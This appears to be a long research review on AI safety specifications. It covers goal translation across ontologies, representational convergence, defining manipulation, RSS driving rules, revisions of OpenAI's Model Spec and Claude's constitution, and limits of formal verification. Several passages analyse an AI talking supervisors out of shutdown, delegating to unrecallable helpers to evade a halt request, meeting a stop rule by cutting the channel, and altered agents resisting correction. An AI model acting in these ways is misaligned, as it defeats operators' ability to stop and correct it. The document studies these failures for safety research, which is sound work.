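If Λ is a natural latent and Bob's variable also satisfies mediation, then Bob's variable determines Λ, because each part contains the information about Λ and Bob's variable accounts for everything the parts have in common. No weaker condition would guarantee a translation, since Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his variable, and Λ would have to be determined by either one. De Blanc's agent could therefore keep its goal, because the temperature can be computed from its quantum model if that model predicts the gas equally well and accounts for what distant portions of the gas have in common.

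*Halted* is less secure. In the old model, the light and the meter always agreed, so either one showed whether the agent had halted. In *delegated*, they disagree, which breaks the redundancy condition. The theorem allows for small errors, measured on average. If the agent is running half the time and delegates one time in a thousand, the meter leaves only about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the light. By that measure, *halted* still translates almost perfectly. But an agent that gains from delegating could delegate much more often.

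Wentworth and Lorell note that natural latents do not always exist. Their theorem also requires the two agents to make the same predictions, at least about X₁ and X₂. Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, studies models whose predictions are only similar. Even identical predictions do not guarantee a similar structure in models with unrestricted hidden states, which resemble de Blanc's. Two narrower classes of models do have a guarantee. In one, the last state, action and observation determine the next state. If two such models make nearly the same predictions, then under mild conditions the simplest versions of both map onto a common model with a small error. Whether neural networks contain models of these kinds is an empirical question.

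### Do neural networks arrive at the same concepts?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality even when they learn from different data for different purposes. Some of the best evidence comes from embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent a text or an image. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated text embeddings from one model's format to another's without any examples of the same text in both. The translations preserved enough information for an attacker to extract sensitive details about the original documents. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) extends the approach to models that handle different kinds of data.

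Measurements of similarity are harder to interpret. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that common measures give larger networks higher scores even when the networks have nothing in common. Wide networks score higher by chance, and deep ones give researchers more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the data to see what chance alone would produce, the apparent convergence in overall geometry largely disappeared, but networks still agreed on which items are close neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) replies that the correction for choosing the best layers can itself remove the trend, so convergence in overall geometry remains an open question.

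*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' similarity was 0.875 in the layers before an answer began to take shape and 0.274 in the layers after. The first figure is weak evidence of shared concepts, because in a separate comparison networks with random weights scored 0.864, higher than trained ones. The drop is more informative because a network's early and late layers are equally wide, so width alone cannot explain it. The models may take in a problem in similar ways but process it differently. The study also found that models resembled each other more on hard problems than on easy ones. The models were fairly small by current standards, but this second pattern held in the two largest, which had 70 and 72 billion parameters.

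*Abstractions are not Natural* raises the objection that a system's concepts can depend on its sensors. A system with a colour camera may form the concept "blue", while an otherwise identical system with a black-and-white camera does not. The light and the meter affect the concept *halted* in the same way.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the networks are converging to, which a specification writer needs to know. Two networks can both represent "consent" as closer to "permission" than to "bicycle" and still differ in whether they classify a patient who was flattered into signing a form as having consented. The convergence experiments measure similarity across many items at once, so they do not show whether a network applies any particular concept to the same cases as people do.

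### Is manipulation a concept that would survive?

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) doubts that some of the most important concepts in AI safety would survive in an accurate model of people. He starts from the ordinary picture of free will, in which a person's will is a cause that has no cause itself. If Bob lies to Alice about what a button does and she presses it, we trace her action to Bob's will and say that he manipulated her. Corrigibility relies on the same picture, because an AI system that talks its supervisors out of shutting it down seems to replace their will with its own.

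Every desire has earlier causes, such as an empty stomach or something a friend said. True information can change what people want as thoroughly as a trick can. Byrnes argues that people tend to call an influence "counsel" if they approve of it and "manipulation" if they don't. An AI system with a good model of people could predict the effects of both equally well, and might justify whatever it was doing as counsel.

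Byrnes looks for a better definition and finds a problem with each candidate:

- *Compare people's desires with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing.* This penalises useful facts along with lies.
- *Forbid the AI to steer what people end up wanting.* To explain something difficult, the AI has to care whether people understand it, and what they believe affects what they want.
- *Treat people as agents if their goals are easier to predict than their methods.* Somebody brainwashed into wanting paperclips, who then pursues them cleverly, still passes.

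In the discussion below the post, Wentworth argues indirectly that a good definition exists. A general intelligence probably solves problems by splitting them into parts. If the process working on one part could overwrite the goals of the others, the system would stop working, so any such system must contain some form of non-manipulation. Wentworth concedes that this doesn't reveal what the definition is. Byrnes replies that human minds don't consist of separate modules like this, and that people work on one part of a plan while keeping its purpose at the back of their minds. Wentworth answers that people often lose sight of the purpose.

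Byrnes presents the conclusion as a current guess, and the failure of some definitions does not prove that all will fail. Physicists define temperature exactly, even though it too depends on ignoring what each particle does. The argument is also much weaker for predicates that do not depend on a theory of free will, such as whether an off switch works. A specification could rely mainly on such predicates and replace "does not manipulate" with narrower rules, such as a ban on false statements. Like Nayebi's truthfulness term, that ban would still permit misleading truths.

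### Keeping several definitions at once

If nobody knows which definition is right, designers need not commit to one. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a guarantee to use a set of specifications, or a probability distribution over them, because writing a single adequate specification may be too difficult. De Blanc similarly suggested giving an agent many possible ontologies and translating its goal into all of them before switching it on. People could then examine doubtful states such as *delegated* in advance, at least in the ontologies they had thought of.

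Suppose the operators' request to halt might mean any of three things:

- *A (weight 60%):* the agent's own program stops.
- *B (38%):* everything it started stops as well.
- *C (2%):* the agent also undoes every change it has made.

The first two correspond to the two mappings of *delegated*. The agent has three plans for a job, and a stop request may arrive at any time:

| Plan | Value of the work | Acceptable under | Probability of being unacceptable |
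|---|---|---|---|
| Use helpers that cannot be recalled | 10 | A | 40% |
| Work alone | 6 | A and B | 2% |
| Do nothing | 0 | A, B and C | 0% |

If the designers require plans to satisfy all three definitions, the agent can only do nothing, because one definition, which almost certainly isn't what the operators meant, rules out everything else. Adding a definition can rule out more plans but can't readmit any. If 20 definitions each rejected a tenth of all plans independently, only 12% of plans would satisfy them all. If two definitions conflict, they may rule out every plan, including doing nothing.

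With weights, the designers can instead set a limit on the probability that a plan is unacceptable. A limit of 50% permits using the helpers, 5% permits working alone, and 1% permits nothing. But at 5%, definition C has no influence on this choice, however serious a violation of it would be. The designers could multiply each probability by the severity of the violation, but they would then need a common scale for different kinds of harm.

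New evidence changes the weights only if it is more likely under some definitions than others. Watching the helpers keep running after a stop request would not change them, because A, B and C differ only on whether that matters. The operators' judgements can. Suppose operators who meant A would object to the helpers 20% of the time, while those who meant B or C would object 90% of the time. If the operators object, Bayes' rule changes the weights on A, B and C to about 25%, 71% and 4%, and the probability that using helpers is unacceptable rises from 40% to 75%.

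B and C predicted the same answer, so the designers need a different question to distinguish them. They could ask whether the agent should have undone its finished work. If operators who meant C would say yes 90% of the time and other operators would say yes 5% of the time, a "no" reduces C's weight to about 0.4%. The agent may then work alone even under the 1% limit. If the agent must satisfy every definition, however, C keeps its veto until somebody removes it. The response rates are assumptions about how people's answers relate to what they want.

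Both methods also assume that the right definition is among the candidates. Suppose an agent that runs an electricity network stops at once, along with its helpers, and restores every setting it changed. It satisfies A, B and C but leaves the network with no one in control. Requiring all three would not prevent this. A combined weight of 99.6% for A and B would not prevent it either, because it shows only that they fit the answers better than C does. Designers could reserve some weight for "none of these", but a definition that nobody has written cannot classify a plan, so the reserved weight can at most prompt the agent to ask people before it acts.

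## How are safety rules for cars and language models revised in practice?

If an agent asks people what a rule means, someone needs the authority to answer and, if necessary, to rewrite the rule. For several years, engineers and AI developers have publicly interpreted and revised two very different kinds of safety rule. Self-driving cars have mathematical formulas for keeping a safe distance, and language models have long documents in ordinary language that describe how they should behave.

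### A formula for not hitting the car in front

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) comes from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, argued that test drives alone could not show a self-driving car to be safe enough. They estimated that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving and assumed that the public would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Confirming a rate that low would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to repeat those miles after changing a single line of the planning software. If engineers instead prove that a driving rule prevents crashes, they can change the software without repeating that work, as long as the software still follows the rule.

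No rule can keep a car out of every accident, because a car surrounded by others cannot stop them from driving into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want a car that never *causes* an accident. They start from the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others and turn it into five common-sense rules, the first of which is not to hit anyone from behind.

Even this rule needed correcting. Their first attempt blames the rear car for any such collision, but if the front car rolls backwards down a hill, the front car is at fault. They therefore limit the rule to cars moving in the same direction and write a separate one for cars moving towards each other. In the first case, the minimum safe distance is

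d = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is the most it may accelerate during that time. After that it must brake at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most B. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s²:

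- While it responds, the rear car covers 10 + 0.4 = 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 m/s.
- It then needs 21.5² / 8 = 57.8 metres to stop.
- The front car needs 20² / 16 = 25 metres to stop.

The safe distance is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres.

The proof assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates throughout the response time and then brakes only as hard as it must, while the front car brakes as hard as the model allows. Because the front car brakes harder, the rear car is faster after their speeds match, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the formula prevents contact at both moments.

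An induction extends this to a whole drive. Two cars can only collide after the distance between them has become unsafe. Once it is unsafe, the rear car must respond as described until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. After stopping, it may not set off while the distance is unsafe. Each unsafe period therefore ends without a collision. The proof covers only planning, not whether the sensors measure the distance correctly or the brakes work.

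### Choosing the numbers

The theorem holds for any values, provided that B is larger than b, so people have to choose them. The value of B matters a great deal. This table keeps the other numbers from the example and assumes cars five metres long:

| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Safe distance | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 43 m | about 1,500 |
| 10 m/s² | 48 m | about 1,350 |
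| No limit | 68 m | about 980 |

If the designers assume that the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s² and it brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car could hit it at about 23 km/h. This would not contradict the theorem, which only covers braking up to the assumed limit. Without such a limit, a car has to treat everything ahead of it as stationary, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider incompatible with normal traffic. They argue that regulators should set the values, with different ones for icy roads or for human drivers. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives an example with a response time of 0.3 seconds and an acceleration of 2 m/s², which would reduce the safe distance from 43 metres to 34.

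Changing a number leaves the theorem intact, although engineers then have to check that each car keeps the new distance. Changing the rule itself is riskier. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a plausible addition requiring a car to speed up slightly when another approaches fast from behind. If the car ahead braked at the same moment, the middle car would have to speed up and slow down at once. Under the original rule, each neighbouring car only sets an upper limit on acceleration, so a car can satisfy every limit by obeying the strictest one.

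### From one lane to an industry standard

Critics of RSS mostly accepted the formula but objected to how the rules were written, organised and proved. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the RSS rules were written in terms of motion and not formalised in a logic, so nobody could derive their consequences. The paper supplies a logic of obligation and permission to make this possible. Hasuo adds that each rule covers one driving scenario, that a complete list of scenarios would be enormous, and that the existing rules were proved by hand, which invites mistakes in complicated cases.

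*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) addresses the last problem for cars following one another, with a proof in the theorem prover KeYmaera X. The researchers also turned their model into code that runs in a driving simulator, so that any crash there would reveal a fault in the model before they verified it.

*Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic* (Hasuo, Eberhart and colleagues, 2022) addresses a different gap. Rules that only prevent collisions do not ensure that a car that needs to pull over reaches a particular spot on the shoulder. As *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) explains, the extended method proves statements of the form [P] α [Q] : S. If P is true when the manoeuvre α begins, then α finishes, Q is true at the end, and S, the absence of collisions, is true throughout. Engineers split the task into lane changes and a final stop,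 then work backwards. The conditions required for the final stop become the goal of the lane change before it, and so on, until the engineers know the conditions under which the car can safely begin. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) applies the approach to junctions.

Hasuo calls such rules "irrevocable" because a proved theorem stays proved and the collection can only grow. But each theorem is useful only while its assumptions fit the traffic. An incomplete collection can still help. Hasuo recommends letting a complex controller, which may contain neural networks, drive the car until one of the distance conditions is about to fail. A simple controller then takes over and carries out the proven response. Where no rule applies, the complex controller keeps driving without a proven response to fall back on.

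Standardisation concentrated on the assumptions. In April 2022, the engineering association IEEE published standard 2846, which sets out a minimum list of assumptions and foreseeable scenarios that developers must consider (IEEE, 2022). IEEE's *Working Group Materials* describe how several safety models besides RSS can use these assumptions. A companion document from 2025, IEEE 3321, offers methods for choosing and validating values for the assumptions, though IEEE's *WG* page cautions that compliance "does not guarantee the safety of the overall system".

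According to IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026), an amendment published that month adds more scenarios and types of road user. Eight companies vote in the working group, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber. Intel, Mobileye's parent company, provided the group's first chair, but neither company is now listed as a voter. Regulators such as the US Department of Transportation occasionally attend as observers. Mobileye's researchers had wanted regulators to set the numbers, but under this standard developers choose them.

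### Rules that a language model interprets

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are natural-language specifications, which are level 2 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" that ranks instructions by their source. A safety rule that nobody can override takes precedence over a user's request for help making a bomb, but a user's request to be insulted for fun overrides a default against abuse.

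OpenAI published the first version in 2024. In February 2025, as *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* notes, it moved rules that had stood above the chain of command inside it, which means that whoever holds the top level can change the others. It also put the text into the public domain and, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, began publishing versions in a public repository. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* give the later changes and the reasons for them:

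| Date | Main changes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | A separate top level, "root"; rules for agents on staying within an agreed scope and limiting side effects | Models were starting to act as well as chat |
| October 2025 | Guidance on delusions, mania and emotional reliance on the model | Users' well-being |
| December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 | Teenagers benefit from clearer boundaries |
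| August 2026 | Clearer rules on false premises; no more guidance written for older models | Some guidance was out of date |
| October 2026 | A new structure based on five values, such as honesty and care | Models need judgement where instructions are silent |

The August change shows that whether a prose instruction is needed can depend on the model. OpenAI had once advised models to show their working on hard calculations before answering, but newer models learn to do so in training. A new model may also interpret an unchanged sentence differently, which would not happen with a formula.

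Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the October version also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found it similar to the previous version in philosophy and in practice. His main objection is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a reader what to do in difficult cases.

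Anthropic changed the constitution for its model Claude more radically. The first version, from May 2023, contained instructions for avoiding harmful or unhelpful answers. *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that Claude struggled to apply them to new situations. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced them with an 84-page text that explains the reasons behind its values. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) notes that a few absolute prohibitions remain, such as the one on helping to make biological weapons.

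OpenAI writes its rules mainly for people, who need to understand and debate them. Mor, Abend and colleagues point out in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that Anthropic writes mainly for Claude itself. Explaining the reasons for a rule may help a model handle cases the rule's writers did not foresee, but it may also make it harder for outsiders to tell whether an answer breaks the rules. OpenAI wants readers to be able to tell clearly whether an answer follows its rules, except in some borderline cases that require judgement.

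### Looking for gaps where models disagree

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested how close the Model Spec came to that aim. The method resembles searching for a case on which two candidate specifications differ, but it compares models instead of formulas. If models trained on the same text answer a question very differently, the text may not settle it.

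The researchers started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, language models wrote a request that forces a choice between the two values, plus versions in which the user clearly favours one of them. In one request, a user preparing to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. After removing failed attempts, they had more than 410,000 scenarios.

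Twelve leading models of the time, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, responded to the scenarios. Another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it). The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the twelve scores, using whichever of the two values divided the models more. If six models score 6 and six score 2, the standard deviation is 2, above the researchers' threshold of 1.5. In a varied subset of 300,000 scenarios, at least two models disagreed significantly in over 220,000, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000.

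The researchers then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, using three models from different companies as judges and taking the majority verdict. An answer failed if the verdict was "non-compliant" or "ambiguous". They drew 1,000 scenarios from each of three groups:

| | Random scenarios | High disagreement among all 12 models | High disagreement among OpenAI's five |
|---|---|---|---|
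| All five answers pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The last row matters most for anyone revising the text, because when five very different answers all fail, the rules most likely leave no acceptable answer. Some of these scenarios exposed a contradiction in the Spec, which told models to assume that users have good intentions but also to avoid giving dangerous information. If a request could come from a researcher or from somebody planning harm, the model broke one of these rules whether it answered or refused.

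Other scenarios showed where the specification lacked detail. When a user in danger asked how to build a gun from household items, every model refused, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges passed all the answers because the specification didn't rank the more helpful ones higher.

The judges also disagreed with one another. Each pair gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of 5,000 answers. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and an OpenAI model wrote one. OpenAI's o3 passed the answer because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out established science made it inaccurate. The Spec required accuracy but did not specify whether an omission can violate that requirement.

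These percentages do not apply to ordinary conversations, because the researchers designed every scenario to create a conflict. They also relied on language models to write the scenarios, score the answers and judge compliance. The method can miss faults that all the models share. For example, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the researchers believe the Spec required them to present such views on request. Because the models agreed, searching only for disagreement would have missed this case.

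### Who may change the rules, and on what evidence?

| | Distance rules for cars | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change them | Anyone can publish a new rule and its proof; eight companies vote on the standard | Any employee can propose a change; staff from several departments approve it |
| What prompts a change | A new scenario, a gap in a proof or a crash in simulation | Public feedback, ambiguities, new policies and new products |
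| Are old cases rechecked? | Old proofs stand, but new numbers mean checking each car again | A test suite covers as many rules as possible with a few examples each |
| Who else takes part | Regulators as observers, and other standards bodies | The public, through feedback forms and organised consultations |

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits several Claude models as authors and thanks external reviewers, but the public could not comment on the text before Anthropic began using it. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that a user extracted the document from Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and that Anthropic confirmed it was part of the model's training.

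The evidence for changing a safety rule is easier to inspect for cars than for language models, because a counterexample to a distance rule is a set of positions and speeds that anyone can check by calculation. When a model's behaviour departs from the Model Spec, OpenAI treats it as a serious bug but may correct either the behaviour or the text. Changing the text is sometimes right, as it was when MongoDB's developers gave up a guarantee on purpose, but it also means the behaviour no longer counts as a violation. OpenAI doesn't describe a fixed test for accepting revisions, such as the one Lanotte's governor applies.

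Rechecking old cases is harder when the rules keep changing. In OpenAI's tests, newer models comply with its rules better than older ones. OpenAI believes most of the improvement is real, but acknowledges that a small part comes from judging older models by rules written after their release. Also scoring each model against the rules in force at its release would separate the two effects.

Both sets of rules come mainly from companies with a stake in the result. Hasuo explains that RSS can settle who is liable for a crash, because a car that followed its principles is not to blame. Manufacturers therefore help define when they would be liable. They also know the most about how their cars behave, so excluding them would make the rules worse.

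A safety specification contains choices about acceptable risk. In *Safeguarded AI*, which sets out a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Ammann treats making those choices informed, and legitimate in the eyes of the people they affect, as an open research problem. Ammann is interested in ways for diverse groups to deliberate over specifications, and in mathematical bargaining methods that combine their preferences even when these are only partly known. Ammann also asks which institutions could keep such decisions open to challenge.

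The braking assumption would suit such a process well. Passengers, the people in the car ahead and everyone waiting in traffic could each propose a following distance between 43 and 68 metres, and someone hurt in a crash could challenge the figure if the manufacturer had disclosed it. A user complaining about a chatbot's answer would first have to establish which rule applied and what it required, and in roughly a quarter to a third of cases the judges in the stress test disagreed on whether an answer complied.

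## Is a guarantee worth having if the specification may be wrong?

Even when everyone agrees what a safety rule means, logic limits what a checker can establish.

### No checker can judge every program

No checker can read any program and always answer correctly whether that program will ever delete the user's backups. If one existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, deletes the backups if the answer is "safe", and does nothing if the answer is "unsafe". Either answer would be wrong. This argument is a version of Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. People can still prove that particular programs are safe.

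A very capable AI system would not remove this limit. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, consider a statistical model that proposes attacks on a program and a verifier that tries each one. A single successful attack proves the program unsafe, but if every attempt fails, the model may not have proposed the right attack yet. A better model finds attacks sooner, but Kang and Kim prove that a search that always stops after some number of attempts still finds nothing wrong with infinitely many unsafe programs.

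Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper who decides which AI-written programs may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for programs to allow and another for programs to refuse, and needs evidence for each decision that a machine can check in finite time. The theorem covers three rules:

| Rule | Can such evidence confirm every violation? | Can it confirm every case of compliance? |
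|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

Running a program long enough will reveal any forbidden action it takes, but a program that has behaved well so far may misbehave at the next step. Leaks are harder to confirm because an observer may not be able to tell whether a program has stopped publishing or is only slow, and the same uncertainty affects unanswered requests. So no finite pair of rulebooks can sort all programs correctly under any of these rules.

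For every rulebook that never clears an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that the rulebook fails to clear. This program searches for evidence in the rulebook that it is safe, and performs the forbidden action only if it finds some. If such evidence existed, the program would find it and perform the action, so the rulebook would have cleared an unsafe program. There is therefore no such evidence, and the program searches forever without doing harm. The program is only slightly longer than the software that checks the rulebook's evidence. Adding a rule to clear it creates a new rulebook, which fails to clear another safe program. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) reaches a related conclusion, that no finite verifier can recognise all compliant cases of arbitrarily high complexity.

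Some difficult programs look ordinary. For example, a program could check each even number from 4 upwards and delete the backups if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which Pérez-Acle still described as an open problem in November 2026.

A time limit makes the question decidable, since the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation until the limit and see what it does. But a checker that is always right will need about that long for some programs. If it finished early, a program that ran the checker on itself would have time left to do the opposite of what the checker predicted. A faster checker must therefore sometimes be wrong or give no answer.

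Nayebi proves a similar result for agents that an attacker has altered, for example by overwriting the ordered values meant to keep an agent corrigible. No procedure can determine, for every altered agent, whether it could ever resist correction. For any program, one can build an agent that does something catastrophic if the program stops and otherwise stays idle. A procedure that could judge every such agent could also determine whether any given program stops, which is impossible.

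The question becomes manageable if the operators ask only about a limited number of steps. Nayebi states that a randomised procedure can then check any agent in time that grows polynomially with the size of its description and the number of steps. The operators can also use it to convince an outsider of the result without revealing the model's weights or its users' data. Such a check would miss an agent that waits until after those steps to violate the specification. If it relies on sampled runs, it also cannot distinguish an impossible violation from a very rare one.

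### Building only what can be checked

Supporters of formal methods usually reply that nobody needs to verify arbitrary programs. Engineers can design systems so that their safety is provable, and a gatekeeper can refuse anything without a proof. Checking a finished proof always ends, even though searching for one may not. In Pérez-Acle's more exact version, a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse, not a way to classify every program. A bank might, for example, accept only programs in which every loop has a fixed maximum number of repetitions. This rule would exclude some harmless programs, which their developers would have to rewrite.

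This reply works well for ordinary software. Nayebi doubts that people would accept such restrictions on AI agents, and prefers to combine probabilistic guarantees with incentives, detection and response. Neural networks are a further difficulty because developers train them instead of designing each step of the computation. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. Treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact would simplify a proof but make its conclusion irrelevant to the model that runs.

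Guaranteed safe AI can avoid part of this problem, because Dalrymple and colleagues allow the verifier to check an AI system's output instead of its internal workings. Suppose an AI system designs a controller for a water pump and supplies a proof that the pressure in a pipe stays below a limit. Engineers can check that proof without understanding the AI system, but they still have to check whether the pipe behaves as the proof assumes.

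### Can a proof cover the physical world?

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, names Hatfield-Dodds's 2024 talk and a 2024 essay by Andrew Dickson as the two most substantive critiques.

Dickson objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, so any "guarantee" about the physical world is an estimate. For example, engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This ruled out certain faults in the program but did not prove that the landing would succeed or that no transistor would fail.

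Dickson's main example is a proposal for DNA synthesis machines with safety proofs, made by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper. Proving that an arbitrary sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on the human body. One of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes of simulated time for a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require detailed measurements of its initial state. Hatfield-Dodds thinks the proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

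Even a correct proof might describe a different machine from the one in the laboratory. Checking this would require a detailed physical inspection, which people who use a chatbot over the internet cannot do at all. Ammann lists this as an open problem for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, because a regulator who accepts a company's proof needs good reason to believe that it is about the company's actual system.

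Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes four levels and regards the gaps between them as a substantial difficulty for all formal methods. For the stop rule, they might look like this:

| Level | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The operators can always stop the agent | They may have overlooked the agent's helpers |
| Specification | G (request → F≤5 halted) | An agent can satisfy it by cutting the channel |
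| Implementation | Code that looks for a request at every step | The code may contain a bug |
| Reality | The computers and cables that carry the request | A cable may fail |

A proof can show that code meets its specification, but not that the specification is right. Hatfield-Dodds argues that adding a world model does not remove the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. That effort might be better spent on threat modelling, which means working out directly what could go wrong and why. Hatfield-Dodds still values formal verification as one method among several, and mainly objects to exaggerated claims for it.

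### Narrower targets and stated assumptions

Some targets require much less knowledge of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI hardware that works only in a permitted location. A synthesiser could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences without simulating the human body. This is a good answer to the objection that the task is impossible, but the guarantee is smaller because the list would not stop a dangerous sequence that nobody had put on it.

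Tegmark and Omohundro also want to narrow the gap between software and hardware, since attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses. As Dalrymple and colleagues describe the plan, engineers would start with simple sensors, memory devices and processors, each with a proof grounded in physics, and combine them into larger systems. A device could also erase its secret keys if anyone tampered with it.

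Dickson thought supporters were promising failure rates of 0%. Agustín Martínez Suñé replies that the approach relies on quantifiable limits to the probability of harm, not on reducing that probability to zero. Such limits can be valuable even if they are only estimates. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory eventually reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

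They give three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model:

- A world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model leads to a weaker guarantee.
- An AI system can only carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably if the world is predictable enough, in which case people should be able to build sufficiently accurate models too.
- Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model states them openly.

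The last answer is the most persuasive, because engineers can inspect and test an assumption once somebody has written it down. The second is weaker, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan and can adjust it along the way, while a verifier needs a model that covers every plan the agent might choose.

Human behaviour is especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose requiring the specification to hold for every reaction in a set of possible reactions. A set that is too small may leave out how somebody actually reacts, but if it includes everything a reader could do with a chatbot's answer, hardly any useful answer will pass. In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a critic asks how anyone would produce a reliable model of this kind for human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it.

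### How errors in a world model add up

Suppose a policy provably meets its specification for n steps according to a world model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the policy should then meet the specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000, this is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The guarantee was certain relative to the model, but it is much weaker in the real world:

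| Chance of a model error per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% |
| 0.0001 | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 0.00001 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

These figures are lower limits. In the other 63% of 1,000-step runs, the model may go wrong at least once, after which the proof no longer applies, but the policy may still behave well.

The formula assumes that if the model has been right so far, its chance of going wrong at the next step is at most ε. If 0.001 is only the overall chance of an error at each step, the errors might be spread so evenly that every 1,000-step run contains one. The chances then have to be added, and 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, so there is no guarantee. *AI Harness* (2026) derives a limit for AI agents without assuming independent errors, but it also gives no guarantee for an endless run if the risk per step is constant.

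In practice ε also varies. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) reviews evidence that a model's errors accumulate when it predicts many steps ahead, and that its accuracy differs between kinds of state. An agent that searches for the plan with the best predicted result may favour situations in which the model overestimates the result, so an error rate measured on typical cases can be too low. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) reports that its own method also loses precision over long runs, where its upper limit on the risk can rise to 100% even if the initial probabilities are tiny.

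Dividing a run into shorter stages does not by itself improve the guarantee. Each 100-step stage has a guarantee of 90.5%, but ten stages together still have only 37%. A monitor can improve the guarantee by comparing the model's predictions with what happens. If it catches 99% of errors early enough for a simple backup system to take over, the chance of an undetected error falls to 0.00001 per step, and the guarantee for 1,000 steps rises to 99%.

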